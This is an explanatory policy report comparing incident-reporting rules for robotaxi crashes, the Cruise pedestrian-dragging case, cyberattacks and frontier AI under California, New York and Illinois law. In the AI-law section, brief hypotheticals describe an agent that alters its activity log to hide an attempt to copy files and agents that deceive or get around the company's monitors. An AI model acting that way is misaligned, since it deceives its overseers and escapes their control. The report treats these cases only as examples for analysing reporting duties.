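Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to fully redact every crash narrative, according to the news site Electrek. Torque News reports that Waymo filed full explanations. While Tesla's narratives were hidden, the public could still see how many people had been hurt and what the cars had hit. When all 17 narratives became public in May 2026, they showed that at least two of the crashes probably happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. That matters because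 a mistake by a remote operator needs a different remedy from a fault in the driving software.

Electrek concluded from the narratives that Tesla's system had not been at fault in most of the crashes. If so, the redactions had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. An AI incident may leave no vehicle damage or police record, so if a company could withhold the whole narrative, the public would have very little information about what happened.

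### Why crash counts need miles

Torque News counted 697 reports from Waymo and 18 from Tesla. These counts alone don't show how dangerous each fleet is, because a fleet that drives more will usually crash more. Suppose one fleet has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 crashes in one million. The first has ten times as many crashes but only two per million miles, compared with ten per million for the second.

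The order does not require companies to report how far their fleets have driven, so outsiders have to estimate it. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. If the fleet had driven 1.2 million miles, the figure would be one every 86,000. The "4x" comes from Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. That comparison is fair only if both figures count the same kinds of crash, and the order includes scrapes that a human driver might never report.

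Even with exact mileage, the counts would have other problems. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash. A company whose cars transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Some reports arrive very late. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding that it had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

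NHTSA can ask companies for mileage. Its settlement with Cruise required the company to report its miles every 90 days, broken down by zip code. To compare companies, the agency would need similar figures from all of them. Counts of AI incidents would need an equivalent to mileage, such as the hours a company's agents had run.

### What Cruise knew when it filed

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

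Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report and NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the September 2024 settlement, together give an unusually exact record of what the company knew and when.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2, 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| October 3, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise publishes a statement that omits the dragging, which its authors do not yet know about |
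| 3:45 a.m. | A director tells an internal channel with 77 members that the car appears to have moved with the pedestrian under it |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to change the public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief NHTSA by video call without mentioning the dragging, and technical trouble keeps that part of the video from playing |
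| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report, which omits the dragging |
| October 11 | Cruise files its ten-day report, which states that there are no updates |
| November 3 | Cruise files an updated report that describes the dragging |

(Quinn Emanuel dates the ten-day report to October 10.)

A paralegal drafted the one-day report and said he had not known about the dragging. But Cruise's policy required approval from a deputy general counsel, who thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes from that morning. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the narrative only had to cover the collision, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

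Before filing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that he had heard nothing from the police, meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates at all and filed the report without a lawyer's review. By then, *Forbes* had published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. NHTSA had received the video a week earlier.

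An NHTSA official raised the dragging with Cruise on October 13. Cruise's chief legal officer asked for a complete report at the start of November, after GM pressed the company. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought the update could omit the dragging, because Cruise was about to describe it in a recall notice. Cruise filed the correction 31 days after the first report.

### The penalties

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to at least two years of extra reporting. It also amended four reports on other, low-speed crashes because they lacked necessary details. In November 2024 it admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if Cruise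 breaks the terms (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The California Public Utilities Commission had already fined the company $112,500, according to SFist (2024).

These fines came to about $2.1 million, and losing its permission to operate probably cost Cruise much more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permit on October 24, 2023, on the grounds that the cars were a danger to the public and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Fortune (2024) reports. It had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation into the cars' safety.

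In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted that it had meant to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise sent NHTSA the video almost an hour before filing the incomplete report, which gives the firm's finding some support. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed any of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also noted that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise's admission is stronger evidence of intent, although a company may settle partly to avoid a trial.

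Sending the video did not make up for the omission. NHTSA had labelled its request for the file as confidential business information, but it publishes the written reports. Anyone who relied on Cruise's first two reports would have thought the car hit the woman and stopped.

### Which errors deserve protection

Shortly after midnight on October 3, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They mistakenly believed this at the time, but they kept giving reporters the same statement into the afternoon, when senior members of the team knew it was false.

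If Cruise had put that line in a report to NHTSA at 1 a.m., a safe harbour should have covered it, provided Cruise corrected it soon after learning the truth. By 2:37 p.m., however, people at Cruise had known about the dragging for almost eleven hours. Protecting the 2:37 p.m. report would have rewarded concealment, and even FERC's policy protects only inadvertent errors.

This assumes that what the company knew matters legally, not just what the paralegal knew. If only the author's knowledge counted, companies would have a reason to keep the people who write their reports uninformed. FDA avoids this problem by starting its 30-day clock when any employee learns of an event. But that test could be harsh if applied to errors. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car, and someone had uploaded his photographs by 2:23 a.m. The director's message came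 at 3:45. A report filed at 3 a.m. that omitted the dragging would have been wrong even though somebody working for Cruise had some understanding of what had happened. A fairer test might depend on when the information reached the people managing the response, though Cruise's one-day report fails either test.

The ten-day report is less clear-cut, because the paralegal may have misread his colleague's reply in good faith. But after the most serious accident in its history, Cruise let him decide alone that nothing had changed. A safe harbour that required reasonable checks, as FERC's does, would not have protected Cruise.

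Today's five-day deadline would give an honest company time to discover a dragging before it reported, but NHTSA might hear of the crash four days later. It would not have prevented Cruise's omission, since Cruise knew the facts within a day. The deadline for corrections matters more. If a company filed on October 7 and learned of the dragging on October 8, its update would not be due until November 15. NHTSA tells companies to flag errors "as soon as possible" but sets no date. A correction clause for AI developers could set a deadline a fixed number of days after the developer discovers the error.

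There is also a case for protecting companies that correct old reports on their own initiative. Cruise amended its four reports on low-speed crashes while settling with NHTSA, and the settlement released it from further civil penalties over its past reports. A company that finds similar gaps while not under investigation has no such assurance and may leave them uncorrected.

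## Cyber incidents: early reports, updates and limits on use

A company under cyberattack may have to report while the intruders are still in its network, so its first account will almost certainly be incomplete. Cruise, by contrast, left facts out of reports on a crash that was already over. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives a company under cyberattack three days to report, requires it to send updates, and limits how regulators and plaintiffs can use the report. By November 2026, no company had been required to file a report under the Act because the government had not finished the rule that brings the duty into force.

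### When the clocks start

The Act applies to companies in critical infrastructure, such as energy, healthcare and information technology. They report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and other agencies defend their networks. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

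A company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. The U.S. Code bars CISA from requiring the report sooner. Some companies wanted the clock to start only once they had confirmed the incident. CISA disagreed in its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), which treats reasonable belief as a much lower threshold than confirmation. CISA expects a company's technical experts, rather than its executives, to reach that belief after hours of analysis, not days.

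A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack itself was too small to be reportable. The start of this deadline is harder to dispute because a payment has a definite time.

Suppose staff at a large hospital arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday to find patient records locked and a ransom note on the screen. They immediately have reason to believe an attack has occurred, so the hospital must report it by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the hospital pays the ransom on Tuesday, it can cover both the attack and the payment in a single report by Thursday's deadline. Under the proposed rule, as the law firm Alston & Bird describes it, if the hospital reports the attack on Wednesday and pays at noon on Friday, it has until noon on Saturday to send a supplemental report.

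### A first report with gaps

The first report has to describe the attack, the weaknesses the intruders exploited, the defences in place and the kinds of information they probably took. The company has to provide these details only "to the extent applicable and available", but missing details do not excuse a late report, as the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* points out.

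The company must "promptly" send a supplemental report whenever it has substantial new or different information, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. If the hospital reports on Wednesday that no patient records seem to have left its network, and finds a week later that the intruders copied 40,000 of them, it has to correct the first report. The Act leaves the exact deadline for these updates to CISA's rule.

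CISA proposes a form on which the company states whether it is updating its report to add facts, correct earlier ones, report a ransom payment or close the case. The company could also use the form to explain that the event was not reportable after all, which a few commenters had asked for. This would make early reporting less risky, because after a false alarm the company would only have to file a second form.

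The Act has no presumption of good faith like the one FERC gives gas traders. Such a presumption is less necessary here because the Act's enforcement provisions contain no fine for a mistaken first report. But CISA's proposal includes penalties for false statements, so a company that knowingly left out the theft of patient records could not safely rely on a later correction.

### What regulators and courts may do with the report

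The Act's main protections appear in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not regulate a company, or take enforcement action against it, using information they obtained solely from the company's report to CISA. This restriction does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by filing with CISA. A company that avoids a second report this way may therefore lose some protection. Regulators may also use the reports when writing new cybersecurity rules.

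Federal agencies may use the reports only for listed purposes, which include countering cyber threats, preventing deaths and prosecuting crimes arising from the reported incident. An investigator could use a lead from the hospital's report to find the attackers, but would have to prove the case with other evidence because the report itself is inadmissible.

Two provisions protect the company in court. The first blocks any lawsuit based solely on the submission of a report that complies with the rule, so it would not stop patients from suing over the theft of their records. The second, which is more useful, keeps the report out of evidence and discovery, along with any document the company created solely to prepare it.

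Reports are also exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws. Filing one does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, and a company can designate its report as commercial and proprietary information.

### What stays exposed

The word "solely" limits several of these protections. If the hospital's security engineer emails a colleague on Monday that the server had missed six months of updates, that email was not written solely to prepare a report. Patients can obtain it in a lawsuit, and a regulator with the necessary powers can demand it, even if the hospital copied that fact into its report to CISA.

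| Record or source | Could a plaintiff or regulator use it against the hospital? |
|---|---|
| The report to CISA | Generally no, though a regulator that accepts it in place of its own report escapes the ban on regulatory use |
| A draft written only for that report | Not in court or in a regulatory proceeding |
| The engineer's email, or server logs | Yes, if they obtain it by ordinary legal means |
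| A technical study used both for repairs and for the report | Probably, unless it is privileged |
| A customer's complaint or a news story | Yes, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence |
| A separate report under another law | Yes, as far as that law allows |

The last row matters a great deal for hospitals because American health privacy law separately requires them to tell the Department of Health and Human Services when a breach exposes patient data. The department publishes the names of organisations with large breaches. It might receive a hospital's CISA report within a day but be unable to base a penalty on it. If it then learned the same facts from the hospital's privacy notice, it could act on them.

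Congress thus protected the report but not the conduct it describes. That is defensible, because patients should not lose a claim when the hospital files a form. But the Act does little about the fear of lawsuits that leads firms to write less down, since the engineer's email creates as much legal risk for the hospital as it did before 2022.

### The cost of staying silent

If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can first ask for information. An answer to that request gets the same protection as a timely report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it.

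A company's answer to a subpoena has much less protection than an incident report. CISA's director may pass the answer to a regulator or to prosecutors, who may use it against the company under the U.S. Code. CISA proposes to withhold all the ordinary protections from these answers, hoping companies will cooperate sooner. The agency also interprets the Act as allowing it to question a company that filed a deficient report or failed to send a required update.

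The hospital could miss its Thursday deadline and still keep the protections if it fully answered CISA's first request. This gives companies a reason to come forward late rather than never, but it may also tempt them to wait and see whether CISA notices. CISA's proposal tries to limit that temptation by allowing the agency to refer serious noncompliance to officials who can bar a company from federal contracts.

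### Warnings now, totals each quarter

U.S. law requires CISA to pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. CISA must also check immediately whether the report concerns a continuing threat. If it does, CISA sends out technical warning signs and defensive measures without naming the victim. If a hospital reports an attack, for example, another hospital might receive the internet address the attack came from and block it the same day.

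Every quarter, CISA must publish "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". In the Act, "anonymized" means de-identified. CISA must also brief congressional leaders each month on the number of reports, trends in them and known uses of the information.

Unlike FDA under its summary programme, CISA would receive the full account within days, so it could still search for clusters hidden by the published totals. The Act does not settle the harder problem of when to tell others about a weakness that nobody has fixed. It only instructs CISA's director to develop principles for the timing, in line with industry practice.

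### The unfinished rule

CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024, and the Act gave it 18 months from then to issue a final rule. It missed that deadline and then a target of September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still pending on November 11. In National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a law firm forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, but the article describes the 2024 proposal's terms as though they were final.

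Companies objected to the number of organisations covered, the cost, and the overlap with other federal reporting duties. CISA can respond by narrowing its definitions or changing the deadline for updates, but it cannot shorten the 72-hour reporting deadline or remove the protections, because Congress wrote those into the Act. To reduce duplicate filing, the Act lets a company report to another federal agency instead, if that agency has an agreement to share reports with CISA and requires similar information on a similar schedule.

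More than four and a half years after the Act became law, there is no evidence on whether its protections make companies report earlier or more frankly. CISA does receive voluntary reports, and on November 9 it introduced a more detailed form for them. The form uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, which should make it easier to tell when two companies have suffered the same kind of attack.

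### Europe asks for a warning before an explanation

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, divides the report into stages. Article 23 covers significant incidents at organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They report to a national cybersecurity response team or another competent authority:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
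2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact.
3. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report with the probable cause and the measures it has taken. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of its handling the incident.

The authority can ask for further updates between these stages. It should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the organisation wants it. This gives the organisation a reason to warn the authority on the first day.

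In the first stage, a company has to report little that it could get badly wrong. If the hospital were in the EU, it could warn the authority by Tuesday morning that it suspected a criminal attack, without guessing how many records the attackers had taken. Under the American Act, the hospital can report at any point within three days. This gives it more time to check its report, but CISA may not learn of the attack until Thursday.

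NIS2 protects the reporter less. Under Article 23, notification alone must not increase an organisation's liability, but the directive has no general ban on using a report's contents in enforcement. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine under national law for breaching the reporting or security duties must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After consulting the organisation, the authority can also inform the public about the incident, or make the organisation do so, if this would help to deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest. EU countries send anonymised and aggregated data to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months.

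An attack on a European hospital can also require a report under data protection law, with its own form and recipient. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which a company could meet several such duties. It also proposed extending the data protection deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The plan needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and it allowed about 18 months after the law entered into force to get the entry point running. Even if the law had been adopted in early 2026, companies would have had to use separate channels well into 2027.

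A single form would save effort, but it would not settle who may use the information. The hospital would still be reporting to both a response team that wants to help and a data protection authority that can fine it.

### Investors learn the company's name

A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must also tell investors about any material cyberattack, which broadly means one that would be important to a reasonable investor. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, the company files a public notice, Form 8-K, within four business days of determining that the incident is material. The notice describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and material effects on the company. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the federal Act does not displace this duty.

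The SEC's reporting period starts later than CISA's, when a company determines that an incident matters to investors. A company may know on Monday that intruders are in its network but need two weeks to make that judgement, which the SEC requires "without unreasonable delay". If some of the required information is still unavailable when the company files, it must say so in the notice. It then has four business days to file an amendment once it determines the information or the information becomes available.

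The notice can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. The company can also delay publication if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. This exception is much narrower than the one in European energy law, which leaves the decision to the company.

Investors can rely on the notice when they trade, so a misleading one can bring penalties. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over their accounts of intrusions linked to SolarWinds software. The SEC found that Unisys, which agreed to pay $4 million, had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The disclosures predated the 2023 rules, but the cases show why lawyers draft such notices carefully and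 why the notices may be of little use to engineers.

Public notices can also help readers identify victims in CISA's de-identified data. If CISA describes an attack that disrupted a large hospital chain in March, and only one chain told investors about such an attack that month, a reader can guess the chain's name even though CISA withheld it.

### Seven days to correct a report on the grid

The electricity grid has a mandatory cyber reporting standard, CIP-008, written and enforced by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that FERC supervises. In 2018 FERC ordered NERC to widen the standard. NERC had recorded no reportable cyber incidents in 2016, although the Department of Energy had received four reports that year under a separate requirement. The old standard covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable,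 so utilities could comply without reporting any others.

The sixth version of the standard, which took effect in January 2021, also covers attempts to compromise important systems. A utility must report an incident within an hour of determining that it is reportable, and an attempt by the end of the next day. It sends the report to the federal government and to the industry's information-sharing centre, which NERC runs separately from its enforcement staff. The first notice describes, as far as the utility knows, the effect on operations, the method of attack, and how far the intruder got or tried to get.

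The utility must then report any new or changed information on those three points within seven calendar days of determining it. If it reports on March 2 that an intruder failed to get into a control centre, and its investigators establish on March 9 that the intruder did get in, the correction is due by March 16. NHTSA's order on automated vehicles can allow more than five weeks.

These short deadlines are workable only because the form requires little information. A utility could not reasonably be expected to explain an attack fully within an hour. The standard also leaves each utility to set its own criteria for what counts as an attempt, so one may report a probe that another ignores, which makes counts of attempts a poor way to compare utilities.

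### Should the public know which utilities broke security rules?

Publishing a utility's violations of security standards raises concerns similar to those raised by publishing the attacks it suffers. For years, NERC published penalty notices that described security violations without naming the offender. In January 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, and news organisations soon identified the unnamed company as Duke Energy. Other people were asking FERC for names under the Freedom of Information Act, and FERC had released some case by case.

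In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise. Each penalty filing would have a public cover letter with the utility's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty. The details of the violation and the repairs would stay confidential.

Those who wanted names published, including the security activist Michael Mabee, who had filed many of the requests, argued that customers and state officials could not hold a utility to account without knowing that it had broken the rules. A fine also deters a company less if its name stays out of the news. Utilities normally repair a violation before the case closes, so on this view publishing an old penalty does little to help an attacker.

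Utilities and their trade associations replied that publishing names would give attackers a list of companies with a record of weak security, and that even a repaired violation might suggest where else to look. They also worried that publicity would make companies less willing to report their own violations. NERC's enforcement depends heavily on these self-reports.

The cover letter's usefulness to an attacker would have depended on how much a standard's number reveals. CIP-007, for example, covers software updates, malicious code, passwords and system monitoring, among other things, so an attacker who learned that a utility had violated it would not know which of these had failed. The concern about self-reporting is harder to dismiss, though a utility that hides a violation risks a larger penalty if auditors find it.

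The dispute ended with more confidentiality for utilities than they had before it. In September 2020 the FERC and NERC staffs abandoned the cover letter, concluding that it would not adequately protect the grid. NERC would now ask FERC to treat every filing on a security violation as confidential in full, and both bodies would stop posting even the versions without names. This removed a possible source of information for attackers, but it also meant that engineers at other utilities could no longer read anonymous accounts of how violations happened.

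## The frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

State laws on frontier AI exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they give developers much less protection in court than Congress gave companies that report cyberattacks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. One covers the most powerful general-purpose models, with deadlines supplied by a voluntary code of practice, and the other covers AI systems in high-risk uses. At the federal level, the United States had a White House demand, voluntary guidance and bills in Congress by November 2026.

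| Rule | Status in November 2026 | First report due | Later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | 15 days | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duty binding since August 2025; code voluntary | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code | Under the code, every four weeks, then a final report |
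| EU, high-risk systems | Adopted but not yet applicable | Two, ten or 15 days | Complete report after an incomplete one |
| US, AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Seven days at most | Compulsory |
| US, White House task force | Demand; process still in design | Immediately | Not settled |

### A high bar for a reportable incident

All three state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they cover nearly the same events. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on the other two. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed a replacement in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier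 AI Models* (2026). Descriptions of the Act from before March 2026 may be out of date.

California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident as any of the same four events: a breach of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or deception of the developer.

Two of those branches depend on what "catastrophic" means. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

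- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. It also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

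If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the developer need not report the theft unless another branch applies, because the first branch requires a death or injury. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft that damages only property, but that definition does not extend the developer's duty to report.

States could still learn of near misses from developers' risk summaries. In California, large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar requirements. A developer that caught an agent evading its controls might mention this in its summary, but the laws do not require summaries to list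 individual events.

### A report of a few lines

California's form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items.

A developer could cover all of them in a few lines. It might write that on March 1 an agent used only inside the company altered its activity log to hide an attempt to copy files, and that the company considers this a deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. An official reading this would not know how the agent got access to the log, whether customers use the same model, or what the company has changed since. None of the three statutes expressly requires those details, but CISA's reports on cyberattacks must describe the weaknesses the intruders exploited and the defences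 in place.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires slightly less. The form must include the question about internal use, but the sentence on what a developer must disclose lists only the other three items, which may be a drafting error.

New York can add reporting or publication duties without a new law, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, may impose them by rule. New York State Senate's *Section 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) mentions "post-critical safety incident information" as one example. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) write regulations on incident reports only to recognise equivalent federal rules.

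Electric utilities also send a brief first notice of a cyberattack, but they must follow up within seven days of learning something new. The state AI laws do not require a follow-up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that the law's purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. A few lines per incident would provide little such evidence. The report lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still faces, and concludes that the state will need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

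### When 15 days begin, and when three do

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define discovery. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, much like the federal Act on cyberattacks. New York allows 72 hours from either that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

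Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, engineers find strong evidence in the logs that an agent has been deceiving the company's monitors. They confirm the deception at 9 a.m. on March 12.

In Illinois the report is due by 9 a.m. on March 4. New York's deadline is probably the same, because New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the law as requiring a report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But a developer could argue that the word "or" lets it wait until it has determined that an incident occurred, which would move the deadline to March 15. That argument isn't available in Illinois, whose law leaves out determination. In California the report is due on March 16 if the log entries amounted to discovery, and on March 27 if only the confirmation did.

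A developer covered by all three laws would probably send the same report everywhere by the earliest deadline. California may therefore get faster reports from 2027 without changing its own law.

All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This authority need not be the agency that collects incident reports. Under the statute, the 24-hour limit applies only if there is still a danger, although a summary in The National Law Review applies it to any incident involving death or serious injury. If a model's failure killed a worker and the operator shut the system down at once, the danger might be over, and California's ordinary 15-day limit would apply.

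Wiley reads New York's law as requiring a developer to report to the state office within 72 hours even if it has already warned the police. California's wording is almost the same, so on that reading a developer there would still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days.

### Who sees the report

In all three states, the agency does not have to release the report under public-records laws. SB 53 justifies this with a finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

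The states differ in whether a developer's report goes to the attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties for breaking the reporting rules. In California, developers file with Cal OES, an emergency agency, which may pass the report on to other state agencies. In New York, the office that receives the report "shall consider" sending it to the attorney general as appropriate, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher that reproduces most of the section. In Illinois, developers must file directly with both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. American aviation takes the opposite approach to Illinois, with pilots reporting to NASA rather than to the regulator.

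Cal OES and California's attorney general may also send reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Illinois has the same rule. New York's office may share reports with any other government body. It weighs factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk, but may choose whether to consider trade secrets. New York's exemption from its public-records law expressly covers reports the office has shared, though state law does not control how a federal agency answers a records request under federal law.

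None of the laws provides for warning other developers. If one company reports that its agents found a way around a common type of monitoring, a competitor using the same type may not hear about it until the state's annual report, and perhaps not even then. Under the federal Act on cyberattacks, by contrast, CISA would issue technical warnings without naming the victim.

California's annual reports begin on January 1, 2027. Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 does not define "anonymized". The word can only mean de-identified here, because Cal OES knows who filed each report. The attorney general must produce a separate annual report on disclosures by employees,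 also anonymised and aggregated.

New York's first annual report is due on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's is due a year later. Both reports must also cover developments relevant to their state's law and recommend any changes to it. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers registered with it, so anyone trying to attribute an incident will have a short list of candidates.

### What happens to an honest mistake

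The developer of the agent that tried to copy files might tell California on March 10 that no files left the company, and engineers might then find on March 20 that some did.

SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If the engineers had checked the relevant logs before March 10 and missed a well-hidden transfer, the developer would have a good defence. If nobody had checked them, the statement might have been made in good faith but would hardly have been reasonable. Illinois has the same exception.

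This gives developers much less protection than FERC's safe harbour gives gas traders. SB 53 contains no presumption of good faith, no promise to overlook inadvertent errors, and no list of steps that a developer could take in advance to be sure of protection.

The exception also covers only the ban on false statements, and the duty to report has no exception of its own. If the developer had filed nothing because it concluded in good faith that the agent's behaviour did not materially raise catastrophic risk, the attorney general could still seek a penalty for failure to report. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could consider the developer's good faith, but the statute does not require it to. In a borderline case, a cautious developer would do better to file than to stay silent, because reasonable errors in a report have some protection.

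After March 20 the developer "may file an amended report". New York and Illinois use the same words. None of the three reporting sections requires a correction, so officials could keep relying on an account that the developer knows to be wrong. The ban on misleading statements applies to making one, and the developer's statement was reasonable when it made it, though an attorney general might argue that leaving it in place is itself misleading. NHTSA's order on automated vehicles and the federal Act on cyberattacks both require corrections. New York's office could probably require them too, through its rulemaking power.

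A truthful report can still hurt the company that files it, because none of the three statutes keeps reports out of evidence or stops a regulator from basing a case on them. The public-records exemption does not by itself defeat a subpoena. All three laws also provide that their duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations of their Acts, so private parties cannot sue a developer merely for filing late, but someone injured by the incident can still sue over the injury. New York also preserves the developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible.

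### Penalties and undetected silence

Large frontier developers in California face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for later ones.

These penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model before its revenue passes $500 million must report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to. Such a company may well have fewer safety staff than its larger rivals.

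The states also need ways to learn of incidents that developers don't report. Members of the public can file reports, but the agencies can choose whether to review them, whereas they must review developers' reports. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are better placed to notice an unreported incident. In California, they may tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law, and the employer may not retaliate. Illinois and California require large developers to run an internal channel that these employees can use anonymously.

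From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual independent audit of each large developer. The auditor checks compliance with the section of SB 315 on safety frameworks, which is separate from the section on incident reports. But a framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and can see unredacted material. An auditor could therefore come across an incident that the company should have reported. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit.

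### Two reporting duties in Europe

A developer may have to report to the European Union about its model, while a business that builds a product on the model must report separately about the product.

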